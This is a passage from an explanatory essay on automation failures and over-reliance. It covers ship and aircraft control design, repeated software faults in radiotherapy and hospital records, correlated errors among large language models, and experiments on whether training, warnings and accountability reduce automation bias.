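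The second mode error concerned the propellers. The ship had two propeller shafts, which sailors could link, or "gang", so that one touch-screen slider changed the speed of both. The crew transferred control of the shafts to the new station one at a time, which unlinked them. The sailor there remembered ticking the box to restore the link, but the ship's logs showed that the shafts were still separate. When told to slow down, the sailor slowed only the left shaft, to 44 revolutions per minute, while the right one stayed at 87, Professional Mariner reports. The uneven thrust turned the ship further left, towards the tanker Alnic MC.

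Sanchez saw that the rudder was at zero and could not understand why the ship was turning. The officers focused on the steering because it had so often given trouble, and they overlooked the throttles. A large red button moved steering to the station where it was pressed, but many of the crew thought it sent steering to the back of the ship. A sailor on the bridge therefore pressed it just after the station at the back had taken control, which returned steering to the bridge. The tanker hit the destroyer 3 minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

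The Navy's report mainly blamed "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance", according to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* put more of the responsibility on the Navy, giving the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB separately found that the touch-screen design had made the errors more likely.

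It is hard to say how much more likely the screens made the accident. The sailor controlling the speed had not slept the night before, and the chief petty officer responsible for training the crew had received at most an hour of instruction on the system. The Navy's manual did not mention the button for ganging the shafts, according to ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. A rested and well-trained crew might have coped with the same screens.

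Older destroyers had two physical throttle levers, which sailors joined by sliding a metal pin, according to The Diplomat (2017). Anyone nearby could see whether the levers were level, and the sailor holding them could feel it. When the Navy surveyed its crews after the collision, their most frequent request was for physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes Rear Admiral Bill Galinis calling the touchscreen system "just overly complex". The Navy planned to install physical throttles on 32 existing destroyers and on newly built ones. In May 2023, sailors from the USS Fitzgerald were still training for an installation due the following year, according to DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*.

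The survey recorded sailors' preferences and did not test whether they make fewer errors with levers. Levers directly address the throttle error, but they would not have shown the helmsman which station had control of the steering.

### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft designers have long disagreed about how much pilots should be able to feel and override. In modern Airbus airliners and in the Boeing 777 and 787, the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Airbus computers normally stop the pilot from banking too steeply or raising the nose so far that the wings stall, losing much of their lift. In the two Boeings, the controls become heavier near such limits, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed them.

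The case for Airbus's approach is that a frightened pilot can pull back as hard as possible without stalling or overstressing the aircraft. The case for Boeing's is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so pilots may sometimes need to go past a limit to avoid something worse.

Boeing and Airbus also differ in what pilots can feel. Boeing links the two pilots' control columns so they move together, and its throttle levers move when the automation changes the thrust. On most Airbus aircraft, each pilot has a sidestick that moves independently of the other's, and the thrust levers stay still while the automation adjusts the engines.

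In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers dropped the protection against stalling. One pilot then held the nose up for most of the fall, but the other pilot's stick did not move with his. The captain returned to the cockpit during the fall but learned what the pilot was doing only when the pilot said so, less than a minute before the crash. All 228 people on board died.

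On Boeing aircraft the throttle levers move with the automatic throttle, but this did not prevent the crash of Asiana flight 214, a 777 that hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013, killing three people. The pilot had pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD. In that mode it no longer controlled airspeed, but the pilot believed that it did. The display showed the mode and the levers stayed at idle, but the crew noticed too late that the aircraft was more than 30 knots too slow. The pilot could not tell from the label or the levers what the mode did.

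Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two companies and conclude that neither approach is perfect. They recommend that manufacturers apply a philosophy consistently and clearly explain any departure from it to people who know the older design.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added a software function called MCAS to the 737 MAX and did not tell the pilots. The aircraft's engines were larger and mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the wings' angle to the oncoming air. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, on the grounds that pilots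 would hardly ever encounter it.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and pushed the nose down. The captain raised the nose with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but it did not stop MCAS.

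The pilots did have some feedback from a wheel beside their seats that turns whenever the stabiliser moves, but another automatic function also turns it in normal flight. The same aircraft had the same fault the day before, and that crew survived by switching off the stabiliser's motor. Their captain reported that the other function, the only one the crew knew about, was running in the wrong direction. Boeing had also meant every MAX to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional extra gauge, which Lion Air had not bought.

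These pilots fought the automation until the end, so they were not over-reliant on it. They could not check what it was doing because they did not know it existed.

After the accident, Boeing sent airlines instructions for handling such a failure. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the motor as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX. Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column.

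### What good feedback requires

Barshi argues that automation should show its current state, any change it is about to make, and any missing condition that will prevent an expected change. If the autopilot on Korean Air Lines flight 007 was waiting to switch modes and nothing alerted the pilots that it had not switched, the flight lacked this last kind of feedback. Barshi quotes Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who call the worst automation "strong, silent, and wrong". Designers cannot guarantee that automation will never be wrong, but they can make it show what it is doing.

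The Royal Majesty's receiver did give some signal, so a signal's position and duration matter too. The NTSB recommended that critical alarms sound until someone turns them off, and that navigation systems compare positions from independent receivers. It also wanted important equipment information to be visible from the main console.

Adding more indications can also hide the important one. The McCain's frequent steering alerts led the captain to choose the mode without the safeguard, and then drew the officers' attention to the wrong problem. The Lion Air pilots had a control column shaking to warn of a stall, and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB later criticised Boeing for assuming that pilots would respond correctly without testing how they handled all these alerts at once.

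Some improvements add nothing to the screen. Rear Admiral Lorin Selby, then the Navy's chief engineer, said at the conference covered by USNI News that sailors should find the ship's heading in the same place on every display. Designers can also delay an alarm until a problem has lasted long enough to matter. The Royal Majesty's earlier GPS interruptions generally ended within a few minutes, so a continuous alarm for each one would have annoyed the crew, and someone might have disconnected it. An alarm with a ten-minute delay would not have sounded for most of those interruptions and would still have warned the crew about 33 hours before the grounding.

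Filtering alarms has its own risks, because the filter is also automation that can fail without the user knowing. As Air France flight 447 fell, its measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning resumed.

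## The view that one fault repeated many times is the main danger

Every 737 MAX carried the same flawed software, so the fault that brought down one aircraft was present in all the others. Some safety engineers regard such common-cause faults as the main danger of automation. They accept that automation usually makes fewer errors than people do, but they point out that a person's slips are mostly unrelated to each other, while a faulty program or stored setting repeats the same error again and again.

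### Scattered errors and repeated ones

Suppose a technologist who chooses the settings for each scan by hand gets one scan in 100 wrong. In 1,000 scans the technologist will make about ten errors, and rarely fewer than four or more than 17. Now suppose the hospital instead uses one stored protocol for all 1,000 scans, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the protocol is wrong. Across many such hospitals, the average is one error per 1,000 scans, a tenth of the technologist's rate. But about 999 hospitals in 1,000 will get every scan right, and the remaining one will get every scan wrong.

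If only the total number of errors matters, the stored protocol is clearly better, so people who worry about repetition have to explain why the distribution of errors matters too. One reason is that a hospital can look after ten injured patients more easily than 1,000. Another is that hospitals often get their settings from the same source. If all 1,000 hospitals use one protocol from the manufacturer, the average is still one error per 1,000 scans. But there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance that a million scans go wrong together, and no hospital would have a correct result to compare them with.

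Repetition also gives staff many chances to notice the same fault. Suppose they recognise each wrong case with probability *d* and stop the process as soon as they do. The first case always goes wrong. The second goes wrong only if staff missed the first, which has probability 1 − *d*, the third only if they missed the first two, and so on. The average number of wrong cases is therefore

$$1 + (1-d) + (1-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{d}$$

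| Chance of recognising each wrong case (invented) | Average number of wrong cases | Number exceeded about one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 460 |
| 5% | 20 | 45 |
| 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 |

The first row is close to what happened at Cedars-Sinai, which at first counted 206 affected patients. Catching the first case of a repeated fault before treatment protects 200 patients on average, compared with one for a one-off error. A check that takes too much work for a routine case may therefore be well worth doing on the first case after somebody changes a setting.

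The formula assumes that every wrong case gives staff a fresh chance to notice, but real faults can be harder or easier to catch than this implies. A check that cannot detect a certain kind of fault will miss every case of it. Several patients with the same odd symptom, however, may raise a suspicion that one patient would not. Symptoms can also take weeks to appear, while the process keeps producing wrong cases.

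Once somebody finds a repeated fault, it is easier to fix than a technologist's separate slips. One correction ends it, and staff can use stored records to identify the people it affected, as Cedars-Sinai did to contact its patients. A technologist who finds one of their own slips still doesn't know where the others are.

### Treatment times in Panama

Between August 2000 and March 2001, the Instituto Oncológico Nacional, Panama's public cancer hospital, gave 28 patients too much radiation because of the way its physicists traced the outlines of shielding blocks on a tablet. These blocks sit in the beam and protect healthy tissue. The hospital treated tumours with gamma rays from a cobalt source, which gives off radiation at a steady rate, so the length of each session determines the dose. A planning program made by Multidata, an American company, used the traced outlines to calculate how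 long each session should last.

The program accepted at most four blocks per beam, but one oncologist wanted a fifth for some patients, to protect the hysterectomy scar. For a while the physicists entered four blocks and left out the smallest, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000 they found that the program would accept all the blocks as one if they traced a loop around the inner edges and then a second around the outer edges. This method was also quicker, so they began to use it for patients with only four blocks.

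The program calculated roughly double the correct treatment time if both loops ran in the same direction, and about the right time if they ran in opposite directions. Nobody had written the method down, and the physicists did not always trace the loops the same way. Cari Borrás, a medical physicist who investigated for the Pan American Health Organization, reports in *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (2006) that the hospital planned 56 patients' treatments with the shortcut. Of these, 28 received between 10% and 105% more than the prescribed dose, with an average of 65%, and the other 28 received about 6% too much on average.

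The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team in May 2001 to examine the patients and test the software. *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) describes the tests. The team planned a plain square beam, then added four blocks in its corners, which should barely change the dose along the middle of the beam. When the team entered each block separately, the calculated dose there was almost the same. When they traced the blocks as one, with both loops in the same direction, the program calculated half the correct dose at a depth of 10 centimetres. It would have doubled the treatment time to deliver the prescribed dose. One small block in one corner produced the same mistake, so the fault did not depend on exceeding the limit of four blocks.

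The program gave no warning, and its diagram of the blocks looked the same whether the calculation was right or wrong. The manual mentioned the limit of four blocks but did not explain how to trace them, and another chapter stated that the direction of an outline made no difference. The manual also instructed users to verify every result independently, which the hospital did not do.

The hospital had a second physicist check and sign each plan, but only to confirm that staff had copied the figures correctly into the patient's chart. Nobody recalculated the treatment time by hand. In one plan that Borrás reproduces, the program gave 1.01 minutes per session instead of 0.50. Staff were treating 70 to 80 patients a day on one machine, and in the evenings often only a technologist was present.

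In November 2000 the oncologists noticed that some patients had unusually prolonged diarrhoea, and asked the physicists to check the plans. The physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong, because they again assumed the computer's figures were correct. More patients fell ill in December, and the physicists did not find the cause until March 2001. Eight of the 28 patients had died by the time of the IAEA's visit, at least five of them probably from the radiation. By August 2005, Borrás reports, 23 had died, at least 18 of them from radiation effects.

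The error also reached a private clinic. One patient stopped treatment at the public hospital after six sessions because of intestinal complications and finished it at the clinic. The clinic's physicist, who also worked at the hospital, took the hospital's treatment time and adjusted it for the strength of the clinic's machine, without realising that it was already wrong. The patient received 93 Gy instead of the prescribed 65 Gy.

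The FDA investigated Multidata and found that the company had already received at least six complaints about errors with certain block shapes. The newest version of its software could still make the same mistake. In Panama, a court sentenced two of the hospital's physicists to four years in prison, and they appealed. Prosecutors charged neither the hospital nor its oncologists.

An error can be repeated many times without software. In Costa Rica in 1996, a physicist who was calibrating a cobalt machine misread decimal fractions of a minute as seconds. Staff then used the resulting dose chart for every patient, and 114 received overdoses in about a month. One person's slip affected the whole hospital because everybody worked from the same chart. Any shared reference can spread an error this way, and automation increases the danger mainly by letting more people share one and giving them less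 reason to check it.

### The unknown queue

Multidata's six complaints show that a fault keeps repeating after people recognise it unless somebody also stops the process. The same thing happened at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) with a new records system from Cerner, which Oracle later bought. In October 2020 the hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the VA to use the system.

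To order a scan or a follow-up appointment, a doctor had to choose a location from a drop-down list, which included locations that the software had not matched to that kind of order. If the doctor chose one of these, the system accepted the order and showed it as complete, but sent it to a holding list known as the unknown queue. The VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reported this in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022).

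Nobody at the hospital was in a position to notice an undelivered order, because the doctor had seen it go through and the clinic that should have received it did not know it existed. Until March 2022, staff could not open the queue of undelivered orders themselves and depended on a daily list from a Cerner employee. One VA leader compared the system to a post office that hides undeliverable letters behind a bush instead of returning them. The department's old system had rejected invalid orders and alerted the doctor.

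Patients noticed the problem first, when some of them asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported it four days after the system started. The next day Cerner found more than 2,000 lost orders from the changeover, when staff had to re-enter old orders by hand. By June 2021 the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders.

Clinical reviewers made 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, of which they classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a doctor had ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, and the order went to the queue. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was admitted to hospital.

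Not all of the 11,000 orders were missed care. About 77% were for radiology, and the department's deputy secretary said the inspectors should not have counted these because they were not unfilled. Radiology staff with the right access could find them in another part of the system. The inspectors replied that staff still had to deal with each one. The deputy secretary also said that human error was the main reason for unfilled orders, but this is true only in the sense that a doctor chose the location, since the system had offered it.

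The dispute over who knew about the queue resembles the one at Cedars-Sinai. Cerner's customers had discussed the queue on a user forum since 2014, and every customer's system could include one. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given the department usable information about it before the system went live. Cerner later produced a document according to which a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but the leader denied to the inspectors having known about it.

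Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021, 11 months after the first report, and added an alert in February 2022. Neither fix was enough, and in May 2022 the inspectors found 206 orders in the queue. On 23 June the head of the records programme told them that the queue held 28 orders on average, but they had found 522 that morning. The VA OIG had recommended that the department review why Cerner had not told the department about the queue, but later closed that recommendation as not implemented. The department did carry out a second recommendation, to evaluate the queue and the fixes.

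### Faults spread across separate users

Someone wearing a faulty sensor at home cannot compare patients with each other, as Panama's oncologists could. In November 2025 Abbott, a medical device company, told customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar, were reading too low. A falsely low reading can lead them to eat sugar they don't need or to skip insulin, and both raise their blood sugar.

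The fault affected about three million sensors from a single production line, according to iHeart's *Malfunctioning Glucose Monitors Linked To 7 Deaths, Over 700 Injuries* (2025). When the FDA issued its first alert on 1 December, Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths. By 7 January 2026 injuries had risen to 860, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, and the agency had put the recall in its most serious class. Abbott associated these reports with the fault, but they do not prove that a wrong reading caused each injury, and some cases probably went unreported.

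Each user saw only their own sensor, and low readings are common for people with diabetes. A user who felt well might check with a finger-prick test and replace the sensor, but that would fix only one of three million. Only the manufacturer, which received the complaints, could see that they had the same cause. When a fault is spread across so many users, *d* depends less on how carefully each user checks than on whether their reports reach one place and somebody there compares them.

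Widely used AI models could repeat the same error many times, because many people put similar questions to the same few systems. The argument goes back to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, they showed that when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm, overall results can be worse than if each used its own less accurate judgement, even when the algorithm looks like the best choice for each of them. Researchers call this shared use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture".

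The simplest safeguard, asking a second model, is less effective than it sounds because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so better models may make fewer but more similar mistakes. When one model marked the others' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

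If *N* advisers make errors that have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

The more correlated ten advisers are, the fewer independent advisers they are worth, from ten at a correlation of 0 to one at a correlation of 1. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, so they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time.

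Using models from different companies helps little. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the same formula the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Counting companies can also overstate how diverse a group of models is (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026).

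*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that models agree "too much" only by comparison with some baseline, and that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion drastically. Kim and colleagues' figure of 33%, for example, assumes that all the wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be chosen. If one is more likely than the others, even two unrelated models will tend to choose the same wrong answer more often than that. This is a good objection to the claim that the models share some defect, but it matters less to someone who wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because the check will miss any wrong answer that both give, whatever the reason.

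It is much less clear whether shared errors have affected people's decisions. Spiro also looked at 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models' answers. The evidence supports a risk of shared errors, but no study cited here has traced a series of injuries to such an error.

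### Checks that can stop a repeated fault

A hand calculation for the first patient in Panama would have given about half the computer's treatment time. After the accident, the IAEA urged hospitals to check the computer's dose by hand for every patient before the first session, and the FDA advised them to verify plans by calculation or by measuring the radiation. These checks work because they do not rely on the program that might be wrong.

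A measurement also has to be able to detect the fault. *Errors in radiation oncology* (Klein, Drzymala and colleagues, 2005) describes 30 months of errors at a St Louis clinic that started 3,964 courses of treatment in that time. Computers stored each patient's settings and checked the treatment machines against them at every session. These computers can catch a mistake made in setting up the machine that day, but if the stored setting is wrong, they repeat the error. The clinic's log lists 103 errors, and staff thought the computers might have passed on 41 of them.

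X-ray images taken with the treatment beam usually revealed a misplaced beam after one session. Wrong doses typically took two to five sessions to find, using a detector on the patient or a physicist's review of the chart. But three patients were treated with a wedge the wrong way round, for one, five and 16 sessions. A wedge is a filter that makes the beam stronger on one side than the other. Staff had been placing the detector in the centre of the beam, where reversing the wedge does not change the dose. After the second case, the clinic moved the detector off centre. The log covers only the errors that staff found, so it cannot show how many escaped all the checks.

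A hard limit takes less work because it needs no extra measurement. The software stops if a value is outside a set range, as the VA's old system rejected invalid orders. But a limit catches only values that would be unusual for any patient. In ten other pelvic treatments that the IAEA team checked in Panama, the times ranged from 0.25 to 0.9 minutes per beam. A limit of one minute would have stopped the plan that doubled the time from 0.50 to 1.01 minutes, but not one that doubled it from 0.3 to 0.6.

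Limits on the maximum dose also do not prevent doses that are too low. Between 1982 and 1990, a hospital in Stoke-on-Trent in England gave 1,045 patients too little radiation because its staff had not fully understood or tested their planning system. Cancer came back at the original site in 492 of them, though some would have relapsed anyway. Too little radiation does not cause burns or bleeding, and a returning cancer looks like bad luck. That may be why the error lasted eight years, compared with seven months in Panama.

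Introducing a system in stages limits the number of people a fault can reach, but only if staff check the early cases thoroughly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hospital tests a new protocol on 50 patients. If staff have a 0.5% chance of recognising each wrong case, they have only a 22% chance of finding a fault during the trial. If measuring the dose each time raises the chance per case to 50%, they have a 97% chance of finding the fault within five patients. A short trial with proper measurements is therefore much better at finding faults than one that lasts until somebody complains.

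In a staged introduction, the later stages also have to wait for the results of the earlier ones. The VA started with one hospital and learned of the lost orders within days. But by May 2022 it had extended the system to hospitals in Walla Walla, Washington, and Columbus, Ohio, and orders were still going to the queue.

Outside audits check a hospital's radiation beams without relying on its own staff. In the most common kind, an auditor posts small radiation detectors to the hospital, which exposes them to a known dose and sends them back. *Remote beam output audits* (Kry, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) reports 210,167 results from four auditing organisations, of which 1,323 (0.63%) were more than 5% away from the intended dose. Because hospitals have many beams, the share of hospitals with at least one such result was higher, at 4.5% in an average year in one North American programme.

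The auditors confirmed the cause of 29 calibration errors in detail, and in 12 of these cases the first audit of the beam had not found the error. In eight of the 12, the beam was correct at the time and the error came later. In the other four, the beam was within the 5% tolerance but consistently high or low, and the pattern emerged over several years. The main weakness of the audits in these cases was therefore that they happened too seldom. If a yearly audit were the only check, a new calibration error would last six months on average. The hospital in Panama gave radiotherapy to about 1,100 people in 2000, so about 550 patients would have started treatment there in that time.

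More frequent audits of this kind would not have helped in Panama, because the cobalt machine was working correctly. It passed a postal audit in August 2000, the month the physicists adopted their shortcut. In February 2001, while patients were still receiving double doses, auditors visited the hospital and tested the planning program as well. They used a beam with one shielding block, and the measured dose was within 2.1% of the intended one. Nobody had told them about the new way of entering several blocks, and there were no written procedures describing it.

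## Do training, warnings and accountability reduce over-reliance?

Hard limits and outside audits can stop an error even when the user is paying little attention. It is often cheaper, though, to try to change the user's behavior through training, warnings or reminders of who is responsible than to change the machine. The views described so far differ on whether this can work. These measures should help if people miss errors because their attention has drifted, but if the screen misleads them, a more careful person will make the same mistake.

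### A second person, a prompt and three kinds of instruction

Skitka's second study tested several remedies at once, using the same flight simulation and imperfect aid as the first. Of the 144 students, 96 flew in crews of two and 48 flew alone. In a crew, the pilot tracked the circle and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the gauges and map while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

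All the students got the same warning about the aid as in the first study. One group then learned that they could check its instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they must. A third group also learned that they must check, and their training explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and told them how to avoid both. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

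| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Students must check, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation reliably cut commission errors, by about a third. The order to check, the second crew member and the word "Verify" had no significant effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

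The prompt's failure makes sense because it appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, so it gave no hint about which to check. It also could not help with omission errors, because the aid shows no message when it misses an event. The training may have helped only with commission errors because students can remember to check an instruction when it appears, whereas catching an event the aid misses requires watching the gauges all the time.

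The second crew member's failure is more surprising, because two people should have twice the chance of noticing a problem. Skitka had considered that they might not, since people often try less hard in a group. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone at spotting brief flashes on a screen. The nurses who questioned Felicity's dalteparin dose also stopped doing so when colleagues told them pharmacy had approved it.

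Even the best-trained students followed more than two of the six wrong instructions, minutes after hearing about this exact mistake. The study did not test them again later, so it does not show how long the benefit would last. It also does not report how many correct instructions they rejected, a number that might have risen too.

### Accountability

In Skitka's first study, students who thought the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This suggested that holding people responsible might help. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested this with two groups and reported an improvement among people who perceived themselves as accountable. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites an experiment in which students showed less automation bias when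 researchers made them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios in which they could make omission and commission errors. Making some of the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and made fewer errors, whichever condition they were in.

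The researchers found this second result by searching the data afterwards, and it does not show that a sense of accountability causes checking. Careful pilots may be more likely both to check and to describe themselves as accountable. The two results could still be consistent if professional pilots already feel answerable for a flight, so an experimenter's demand adds little, while students taking part for course credit start with almost no such feeling. In that case, holding people accountable would help mainly those who do not already feel answerable.

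Telling people they are responsible may also differ from holding them accountable for the result. In an experiment on hiring with an AI tool, reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Changing the screen to show ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did help.

Accountability usually relies on people's own accounts of what they did, which are unreliable. Pilots in the cockpit study were likely to "remember" seeing expected signals that had not been there. If an airline had asked them afterwards whether they had checked, they would sometimes have said yes, sincerely but wrongly.

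### Practising with automation that fails

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology compared telling operators that an automated aid can fail with letting them see it fail, using a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Operators could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, valves and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had to record a carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a symbol that appeared at random.

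*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students learned to use a diagnostic aid. All of them heard that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had spotted. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

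When the automation first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen some in training. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22.2% and 18.2%. The gap narrowed because the first group improved, most likely by learning from its first error, and not because the training wore off. All of the training's measured benefit came at the first missed fault, in an experiment with 23 usable participants.

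The training made almost no difference to whether students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of them did. Those who had seen the aid miss faults clicked on more readings while it was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. By contrast, in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely between alarms.

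So people learn about the particular failure they have seen. The *Royal Majesty*'s earlier GPS failures, for example, had not prepared its officers for one that set off no loud alarm. Trainers can rehearse only the failures they know about, so they could not have rehearsed the fault in Panama's planning program before somebody discovered it.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested how 88 engineering students responded to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving the wrong diagnosis the researchers were studying.

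| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single early failure therefore cut commission errors by more than three-quarters, although only 11 people made such an error. Students who had experienced a failure kept checking throughout sessions of up to two hours. They looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they did not check less as it recovered.

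Among students who had seen no failure, more followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones than after 20. The attention model predicts the opposite, because a longer run of correct diagnoses should make people check less. The difference is too small to count against the model, but it does not support the model either.

The same work shows that extra checking does not always stop people from following a wrong aid. In a first experiment with 56 students, 18 of the 42 who had an aid followed its first wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the fault correctly. Of the 18, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the error slowed down.

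In the second experiment, the simulation stopped once the student made a decision, and the researchers asked what the student had seen. Five of the 11 who erred had opened all the necessary readings, but four of the five could not report them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower than normal. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Someone checking only a log of opened screens would have judged all five students careful.

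Unlike most workplaces, the simulation made errors obvious at once, because the warning light stayed red when a student sent the wrong repair order. Doctors who pick the wrong item from a menu seldom find out, which may be why technology-related errors were still occurring at the Australian children's hospital four years after installation.

### Warned drivers on a test track

Drivers in the Volvo experiments knew what the car could not do. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a Swedish test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automated car did not brake, steer or warn the driver. Of the 76 drivers who faced this, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

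In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) gave 16 drivers written information and 60 drivers detailed classroom training. They told all the drivers to supervise continuously, as they would in normal driving, and to step in whenever necessary. They also gave examples of situations that the car could not handle, including objects in the lane, and explained that drivers could steer or brake at any time. During the drive, anyone who looked away for too long got a message to watch the road.

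Drivers could see the object from about 200 metres away, but the vehicle ahead then hid it again until about three seconds before impact. Some drivers hit it without ever putting their hands on the wheel. Requiring 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to the crash rate. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

Here the warnings kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but that did not prevent every crash, because drivers saw the object and waited for the car to deal with it. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the object crashed. They gave that rating after the event, however, so some may have been explaining their own behaviour.

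Every driver in the experiment received instructions, so nobody knows how many would have crashed without them. Most retellings still treat it as proof that warnings do not work. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, for example, uses it to show that people trust machines even when told not to. The experiment does show that more than a quarter of drivers were unprepared even after a good explanation, which is a serious problem. The drivers were also on a closed track with a safety driver in the back seat, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything.

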